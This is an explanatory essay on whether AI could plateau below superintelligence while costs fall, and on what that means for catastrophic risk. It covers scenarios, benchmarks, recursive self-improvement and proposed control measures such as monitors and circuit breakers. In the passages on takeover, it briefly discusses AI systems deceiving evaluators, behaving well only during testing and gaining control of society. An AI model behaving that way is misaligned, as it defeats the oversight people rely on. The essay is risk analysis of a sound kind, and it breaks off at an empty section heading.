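# An AI plateau below superintelligence with falling costs: how plausible it is and what it would mean for catastrophic risk

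## The scenario and the terms it needs

An AI plateau is a period of years in which the most capable AI systems stop improving, or improve far more slowly than before. In the scenario considered here, the best systems level off below superintelligence while the cost of training and running a system of any given ability keeps falling. The two questions are how plausible this scenario is, and whether cheap, widespread AI of limited ability would lower the risk of catastrophe or only change who can cause one and how. Catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society.

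The scenario separates two quantities that have recently moved together. Frontier capability is what the best existing system can do. Price at fixed capability is the cost of reaching a set score or finishing a set task at a given date. Each can change or stay the same independently of the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Cost of a given ability falls | Cost of a given ability stays flat |
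|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability rises | The pattern of recent years: new abilities appear at the top and soon become cheap | New abilities appear but stay as expensive as on the day they arrived |
| Frontier capability is flat | The plateau scenario: nothing new at the top, while existing abilities reach more and more people | Stagnation on both counts: the same systems at the same prices |

Forecasters have described the lower left box before. In "The Plateau", a scenario from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a shortage of training data limits progress, American investment stalls, and by 2027 attention shifts to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a "Slow Burn" future in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Both scenarios place the plateau at a low level of capability.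 CFG's 2026 models still fumble basic reasoning, unlike the real systems at the end of 2026, so a plateau that began now would have the same shape but at a higher level of capability.

### AGI, superintelligence and the space between

The definitions in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, help to specify what "below superintelligence" means. The report treats machine intelligence as a continuum and marks two regions on it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, which the report defines as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds what large groups of human experts can achieve on virtually all tasks, so a program that beats everyone in only one domain, such as AlphaGo at Go, does not qualify.

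For the higher bar, they suggest a comparison with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and learning available in 2010. Even ten thousand experts, the bottom of the range, would put in 100,000 person-years of work. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit is there because experts with better tools might build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem.

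AI could plateau at many levels below that bar. It could match the median office worker and stop there. It could match a good specialist in every subject, a level that Genewein and colleagues place between their two definitions, though they grant that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. It could do the work of a fifty-person laboratory and still fall far short of the bar. A world with cheap copies of a median office worker would have little in common with a world with cheap copies of a good virologist.

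Different abilities may also level off at different levels. Researchers call the profile of current systems jagged because they far exceed people on some tasks and fail at others that people can manage. Genewein and colleagues expect progress to be jagged too. They also doubt that the human level is a natural stopping point, at least for large collectives of AI systems, because digital minds run faster on more hardware and can share what they learn. They think diminishing returns or hard limits on computing would determine where progress stops.

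### Training, inference and effective compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. During training, a computer works through large amounts of data and adjusts the parameters step by step so that the model gets better at an objective, such as predicting the next word or reaching the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Inference is the use of the trained model, and every task requires computing work. Compute means the computing work done in either training or inference. Since 2024, developers have used more compute at inference by having models reason through a problem before answering.

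A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data and training compute. Researchers found that performance improves predictably as these grow, and developers have relied on the pattern for over a decade. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) caution that scaling laws are trends in past data. The laws do not guarantee that the next increase will produce a practically useful gain.

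Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by those gains. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on training this year and $250 million next year. Meanwhile, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third. The laboratory's effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.5 × 3, or about 11. Genewein and colleagues use the same three growth rates for the whole field and round the product down to a factor of ten per year, which they consider conservative.

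If spending stays constant, improvements in hardware and methods still cut the cost of a $100 million job to about $22 million a year later. The plateau scenario relies on this arithmetic, because neither factor requires anyone to build a stronger system. For running models, Genewein and colleagues assume that costs fall fourfold each year, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They conclude that today's AI abilities would probably become a commodity even if the frontier made no further breakthroughs. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that hardware and methods keep improving at their old pace during a stall.

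The frontier can still stall. Effective compute might stop growing because money, chips, electricity or data run short. Or it might keep growing while each added unit improves ability less. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, then tenfold growth every year yields one step a year, and slower growth means slower progress.

### Three kinds of plateau

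A hard ceiling is a level of capability that current methods cannot exceed with any affordable amount of compute. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply beyond that. One argument for such a ceiling in AI is that models mostly memorise and interpolate, and their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues report that other researchers dispute this, and cite studies in which models form abstract concepts and reason with them.

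In a slowdown to a crawl, gains continue but become small and expensive. The OECD paper compares this to antibiotic discovery, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as researchers exhausted what existing methods could easily find. A crawl counts as a plateau only if it is slow enough. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, the frontier has lately risen by 14 points a year. A drop to 10 points a year would still be a boom, but several years at one or two points would be a plateau. During the first of those years, observers would struggle to tell it from a hard ceiling.

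The remaining kind of limit is one that governments or companies impose by law or agreement. Hobbs and colleagues list policy, deliberate or unintended, among the possible causes of a stall. Under an imposed limit, developers may know how to build a stronger system but refrain. Getting past a technical ceiling requires a new idea, whereas the people who impose a limit can lift it, and others can break it.

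### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence available up to October 2025 to describe four broad paths for AI to 2030. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though businesses keep adopting them and building applications. In "Progress Slows", AI reliably handles well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In "Progress Continues", AI does professional work that would take a person about a month, but only in purely digital settings. In "Progress Accelerates", it matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to these paths. The experts they consulted mostly described capability levels in line with the "slows" and "continues" paths, and all of them considered a wide range plausible.

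The paper also includes variants in which abilities level off unevenly. In one, "AI as a Narrow Tool", training on problems with checkable answers makes systems much better at coding and mathematics, but the gains do not carry over to other work, and the systems cannot chain tasks together towards larger goals.

Hobbs and colleagues made the paths concrete with time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can manage. The AI usually finishes them much faster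 than the person would. The OECD paper extrapolates these horizons to mid-2030.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software engineering | Mathematics | Using a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 17 days | 3 hours |
| Continues | Doublings keep their current pace | 24 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
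| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |

In software, AI had passed the "stalls" level before the paper came out on 3 February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the leading model in mid-January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above four hours.

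By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

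Whether a working week exceeds the "two days" of the "Progress Slows" scenario depends on the length of a day. The OECD's days appear to be 24 hours long, because eight doublings of the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 in 2025 come to 584 hours, or about 24 such days, which matches the "continues" figure. Two days are then 48 hours, so a 40-hour week would put the systems of late 2026 just under the level that "Progress Slows" reaches in mid-2030, more than three years early.

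These lengths are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would reduce 40 hours to about 17, which is well short of the "slows" level but still four times the "stalls" level.

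A larger doubt is whether the benchmark tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use in their own research. For the start of September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. METR's own explanations account for part of such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and its human times resemble those of a new hire who does not know the project. The OECD's task lengths come from similar benchmarks, so its scenarios can still be compared with present systems, but the comparison does not show that AI can take over a week of somebody's actual job.

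So the "stalls" scenario is out of date as a description of software ability in 2030, unless AI gets worse. A later stall remains possible, and Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then plateau.

### The starting level in December 2026

A plateau that began now would start from systems that are extremely good at problems with checkable answers. Genewein and colleagues list some of the results. AI has proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. It has translated a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In October it also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow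 describes the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Current systems are weaker at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Many of the results they list took a lot of money and computing. In the plateau scenario, nothing much stronger arrives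 for years, but the cost of such runs falls to a few dollars.

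## The view that AI will level off and society can manage it

People who find the plateau scenario reassuring tend to believe that present methods will stop short of superintelligence and that society can cope with AI at the level it reaches. Neither belief depends on the other. The best-known argument that society can cope is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely rather than level off. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

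### Why the effects may come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, application and adoption. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, developers then turn it into products, and the products spread as people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours because it could play against itself without any risk to people. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of road testing. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers have to wait for failures to learn from, and the public may not want to be test subjects while they do.

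Adoption is slower still. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric generator. The large gains took about 40 years because owners first had to rebuild their factories around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers.

In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applies this reasoning to programming. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. AI speeds up that third, but someone still has to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

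Narayanan's research group also tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, built on models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters to users because a score of 70% could mean that an agent always succeeds on seven tasks in ten, which a company can then hand to it, or that it fails at random on three attempts in ten, whatever the task.

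All this is good evidence about the economy but much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. An attacker does not have to reorganise a factory or persuade a cautious profession to adopt AI, and one early adopter with bad intentions may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one set without the other.

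### Ability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their safety argument by distinguishing capability from power, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people working with AI. They predict that AI alone will do far better only in a few fields like chess, where fast calculation decides the outcome.

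Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor see limits that more intelligence would not remove. Nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because small disturbances grow too fast. New medical treatments need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, no matter how intelligent the designer is. They also make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

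On this account, people lose control of AI in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power lets them act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by using methods from engineering and computer security to keep capable systems from acquiring much power. An AI system would get access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers would stop it if it crossed a safety threshold, and simpler, more reliable programs would monitor the more capable ones. They do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think that capable systems will inevitably gain power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims that people intend.

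*AI as Normal Technology* concludes that controlling AI requires no technical breakthrough. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), calls technical progress on alignment urgent and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that suggestion does not answer their argument. The harder problem is whether people will withhold power from AI systems when trusting them with it becomes very profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on market forces, backed by regulation, to punish companies whose AI is poorly controlled.

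### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that prepare society to absorb harm from AI. They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to limit capable AI to a few actors. They also doubt that developers can train a model to refuse every harmful request, because harm often depends on context the model lacks. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask for a summary of a public profile and then for a persuasive email, and each request would look like ordinary marketing. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the checks where people buy materials and suppliers screen orders.

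Restriction also has drawbacks. It concentrates AI in a few companies and governments. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan adds that restriction makes shocks more sudden when they come. Defenders would have had no practice against a capability that leaked after years of confinement.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open-source AI makes society more resilient against people with bad aims, but could also release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. They see no compromise that removes this conflict. A lasting plateau would remove most of it, since there would be no superintelligence to release. Their policy advice is therefore safest under a plateau, which they do not predict.

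### The authors' answer to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow effects never relied on AI capabilities levelling off. Their 2025 guide told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 not to treat that as a reason to agree with them, or a breakthrough the next day as a reason to disagree. The same reasoning applies to the theorems AI proved in 2026. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption, control and harm can test their main thesis.

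Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, has shifted. The 2025 guide said the framework would hold even if this happened. In the July keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that self-improvement leads automatically to superintelligence, and treated self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly distinguishes faster improvement of models from faster change in society, and suggests that better capabilities will remove the barriers to deployment less easily than people assume.

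In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research work AI does. Narayanan answered that the highest level of automation was still at 0%, and that even if AI fully automated separate tasks, people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between them. Narayanan wants to keep this human bottleneck because it gives people points at which to intervene. A closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people, would remove the bottleneck. Although Narayanan is the leading advocate of resilience, he now favours a restriction here, and considers regulating such a loop better than limiting computing power. This exception matters because Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement, though not inevitable, could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

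### Whether present methods fall short

Other writers do expect the methods themselves to reach a limit. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, that larger language models will not be nearly enough, and that many key innovations are missing. He thinks those who hope that models will find these innovations themselves are avoiding the technical question.

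Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company, thinks language models are limited because they learn mainly by predicting text. He argues that planning in the real world requires a world model, an internal simulation of how a situation would change under different actions, which a system has to learn largely from video and other sensory data. Without one, a language model can describe how to pour water but cannot reliably anticipate what happens when the glass tips.

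Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. They need far more examples to learn from, and they do well on tests but struggle with closely related problems. He concluded that the field needed new research ideas more than further scaling. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. His view gives only partial support to a plateau, because he expects progress to continue.

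A related argument is that AI may face an abstraction barrier. A model that learns from human writing absorbs concepts that people have already formed, such as the gene or the prime number. It may become very good at combining them but never form new ones, in which case AI would level off near the limit of what existing concepts can express. Narayanan suggests a mechanism in a keynote. People seem to build complex ideas from a few basic units of meaning, and they revise their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, which is why sleeping on a problem can help. Today's models do not improve their representations in this way. Narayanan presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

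Research habits might also slow the search for a replacement for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that the transformer has dominated for most of a decade despite known weaknesses. It cites a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers.

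### The theorems as a test

The hardest test of these arguments came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that is probably more Lean than people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

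Few people had expected AI to produce an apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. It listed an earlier attempt by Claude on the hypothesis among results that showed both the power and the limits of AI. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner on the eve of the announcement asked whether such a proof was still several years away.

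The proof undermines one of LeCun's older arguments, that errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step and cannot recover, its chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A model that erred once in a million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of writing 17 million correct lines. This calculation did not apply to Claude because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again. Most work outside mathematics and programming has no such checker, so the argument still has some force there. The proof does not bear on LeCun's claim about the physical world, since proving a theorem about prime numbers requires no knowledge of how physical objects behave.

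Sutskever's objection that models fail to generalise also holds, in a narrower form. The theorems show extraordinary ability in a field where a computer can mark millions of practice answers, but not that this ability carries over to fields where answers cannot be checked that way. The weak research designs that METR's staff saw from AI suggest that much of it does not. Models can, however, do more than recombine solutions they have seen. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to copy, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis contradicted what much of the field had assumed.

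The evidence on the abstraction barrier is harder to interpret. Frank (2026) observed in October, in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, that people had given AI both the problems and the history of work on them. Every mathematician who tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis had both too, so that alone cannot explain AI's success. Mathematicians will have to digest the proof before they can say whether it contains a new idea or only an enormous amount of careful work with old ones. Days after its release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for work with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*. For now, the theorems show that any barrier is not low enough to stop AI from solving some problems that defeated people for more than a century, but there could still be a barrier to choosing new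 questions and founding new fields.

The proof supports the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can control work they cannot do themselves, because a simple, trusted program checked the output of a far more capable one, a method the essay recommends. But it weakens the essay's comparison of a person using AI to a crane operator. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports that one of November's major proofs is not yet fully understood by its author. Mathematics now looks more like chess than one would expect from the essay's short list of exceptions.

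Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, draws a much darker conclusion in a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Narayanan's July keynote partly answers this by arguing that self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because speed and efficiency are easy to measure, whereas creativity is hard even to define as a test. If that is right, AI research by AI would lead almost exactly to the plateau scenario, in which existing abilities get cheaper but the most advanced systems don't improve much without new ideas. The argument assumes that AI research, unlike mathematics, depends on abilities that are hard to test. Narayanan's group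 has found that agents lack creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but Narayanan allows that they could overcome those weaknesses soon.

### How a plateau could lower the danger

The argument that the world would be safer if the methods fell short has three steps. First, taking control from humanity requires abilities far above human ones. Second, AI that plateaus below superintelligence would lack those abilities. Third, the extra years would give alignment research, law and defences time to catch up.

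The argument for the first step is that people hold the weapons, the power stations and the courts, and would have AI tools of their own. A system about as able as a good expert would face millions of opponents of similar ability. But people could also hand an AI control that it could not have seized. Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction between ability and power strengthens this objection, because even a mediocre system would be very powerful if it were put in charge of an army. They reply that organisations extend trust gradually, so a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be withdrawn long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

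That safeguard fails if a system behaves well only during testing. The essay acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deception, and treats this as an engineering problem, made easier because engineers can examine a model's internals. In the keynote, Narayanan goes further and says that AI that owned companies and hired and fired people would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy even if it were perfectly aligned, so policy has to prevent it. The first step is therefore convincing about a takeover that people resist, but it gives little reassurance about people willingly handing over control bit by bit.

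The main problem with the second step is that AI abilities are uneven. A system well short of superintelligence can still be superhuman at finding flaws in software, as the Linux results suggest. Defenders of the argument can answer that controlling a whole society also takes planning, persuasion and practical judgment, so superiority in one field is not enough. That is a fair answer about AI takeover, but it does not address large numbers of cheap copies working together, or people who use AI to cause mass death, which does not require superintelligence. The step also assumes that the plateau lasts, but a new method could end it abruptly.

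The third step has the most developed literature. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It divides the measures into those that make a harmful use less likely, those that stop the use from causing damage, and those that limit the consequences once damage has begun. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be criminal penalties, patched software and a backup system that keeps the wards running. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, which become less practical as more developers reach a given capability.

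Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. At first, only a few well-funded developers can produce the capability. Governments and companies can use the buffer to study the danger and strengthen their defences before cheaper systems gain the same capability.

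A plateau changes these buffers in defenders' favour. While the frontier advances, each new capability opens another buffer, and institutions have to prepare for several dangers at once. When the advance stops, vaccine makers, software firms and courts can work through a fixed set of threats, and alignment researchers can study one generation of models for years instead of months. As those models become cheaper, universities can afford experiments that only large companies could run before.

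But falling costs also remove the last buffer, which is the high price of dangerous tasks. At the fourfold annual fall that Genewein and colleagues assume, a dangerous task that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. They also cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, the same drop would take about two years and eight months. A hospital network can patch its software in that time, but a country that needs new laboratories, new vaccine factories or an international treaty may not be ready.

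Governments also may not use the time a plateau would give them. A plateau would make AI less alarming, which could reduce funding and political attention for the work that needs to be done in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that most of the measures they recommend, such as secure infrastructure and better monitoring of how people misuse AI, are worth having whether or not AI levels off, so governments can start on them without waiting for a plateau.

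## The view that progress will continue past human level

Other researchers and commentators expect no such plateau. They argue that AI capability has risen steadily for years and that there is no particular reason for it to stop at the human level. AI now also does part of the work of improving AI, so they expect progress to speed up as AI gets better at research. On this view, a lasting plateau would need a cause strong enough to outweigh AI's contribution to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

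### The trend and a test on real work

Epoch AI measures the trend by fitting a straight line through the models that set a new record on its Capabilities Index when they came out. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line has risen by 14 points a year. The line for models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025, rose by only 6 points a year. Epoch had earlier looked for such an acceleration in four measures of capability, including its combined index of mathematics tests and METR's time horizons, and found one in the Capabilities Index and some of the others.

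So one new method more than doubled the pace. People who expect progress to continue can take this as a sign that the field will find another method when it needs one. But the pace may depend on such discoveries, and it could drop back to 6 points a year when the gains from reasoning run out, though that would still be too fast to count as a plateau.

The latest record score shows no sign that progress is levelling off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's trend line, fitted to record-setting models released up to June, gives about 168 for that week. At 14 points a year, Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the top of the range in which Epoch expected nine out of ten new records to fall, so this score alone does not establish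 that the trend has steepened.

The index does not mark human level or superintelligence, and its benchmarks are easier to score than the work in most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch, a small research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores ever recorded, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the index as a countdown to superintelligence. But the result is weak evidence about whether models are approaching Epoch's standard, because a model can improve a great deal and still fall below it, and one round of tests cannot show how fast the gap is closing.

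### How AI could speed up its own progress

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop. Researchers at an AI company look for methods that get more capability out of the same chips. A better method produces a better model, which helps them find the next method sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

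Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to software research, usually called *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency (the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do) doubles when the total research ever done on AI software doubles. Doubling the research makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

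The threshold is *r* = 1. If AI has taken over all of the research and the number of chips stays the same, the speed of research is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of total research requires twice as much work as the one before, but the AI works 2^*r* times as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2 ÷ 2^*r*, or 2^(1 − *r*). Successive doublings therefore get quicker if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The table shows one case of each, both starting with a doubling that takes a year.

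| Doubling of total research | Months it takes if *r* = 1.5 | Software efficiency afterwards | Months it takes if *r* = 0.5 | Software efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2.8 times the start | 12 | 1.4 times the start |
| Second | 8.5 | 8 times | 17 | 2 times |
| Third | 6 | 23 times | 24 | 2.8 times |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 64 times | 34 | 4 times |
| Fifth | 3 | 181 times | 48 | 5.7 times |

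If *r* is 1.5, the first five doublings take just under three years. The next five take six months and make software another 181 times as efficient. A gain of that size would take 27 months at the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues assume. If *r* is 0.5, the first five doublings take 11 years and the next five take more than 60.

Taken literally, the faster case reaches infinite efficiency after 41 months, which is impossible. Software efficiency must have some limit, and *r* would fall as software approached it. The slower case assumes a fixed number of chips, so it does not by itself imply a plateau. If companies keep adding chips at a steady percentage rate and *r* stays at 0.5, total research eventually grows at twice that rate, so the loop amplifies ordinary progress without causing an explosion. For frontier AI to plateau, growth in chips and other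 inputs would have to stop too.

Nobody has measured *r* for research done entirely by AI, and estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Combining this with their judgments about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve, they estimated about a 60% chance that automating AI research would lead to more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. The median value of *r* on its own would give a fairly slow start. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would still take about seven months.

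### Harder ideas and slow experiments

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a loop would run for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that growth runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that exponential improvements in computing have often produced only linear gains in ability. He thinks people who predict sustained, accelerating growth therefore need very strong evidence and have not supplied it.

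Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining the usual doubling of chip density every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times, or roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. People did this research rather than the chips themselves, so chips did not improve explosively.

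Thorstad's point about linear gains is harder to answer. The Epoch index rises by a fairly constant number of points a year while effective compute multiplies. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 14 points, a 181-fold increase adds about 32, so an explosion in efficiency would produce a much less dramatic rise in ability. That rise would still be large, equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model of June 2024, and Claude Fable 5, the leading model of June 2026. In the faster case in the table, the sixth to tenth doublings would cover that gap in six months. No one knows how many gains of this size separate today's systems from superintelligence.

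Bottlenecks matter most where research cannot be done in parallel, because extra researchers cannot learn from an experiment before it finishes. Suppose one round of research takes 30 days, 20 for a training run and 10 for thinking and coding. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the round still takes 21 days. Large teams also duplicate work and wait for one another. If doubling the number of AI researchers raises their combined output by a factor of only 1.4, the effective *r* is halved. The explosive case in the table then drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and its acceleration dies out.

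Making each researcher faster avoids some of these losses. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that a company could match the effect by hiring any number of people. Researchers in the bubble would still have to wait for the training run, though.

### What AI already does for AI research

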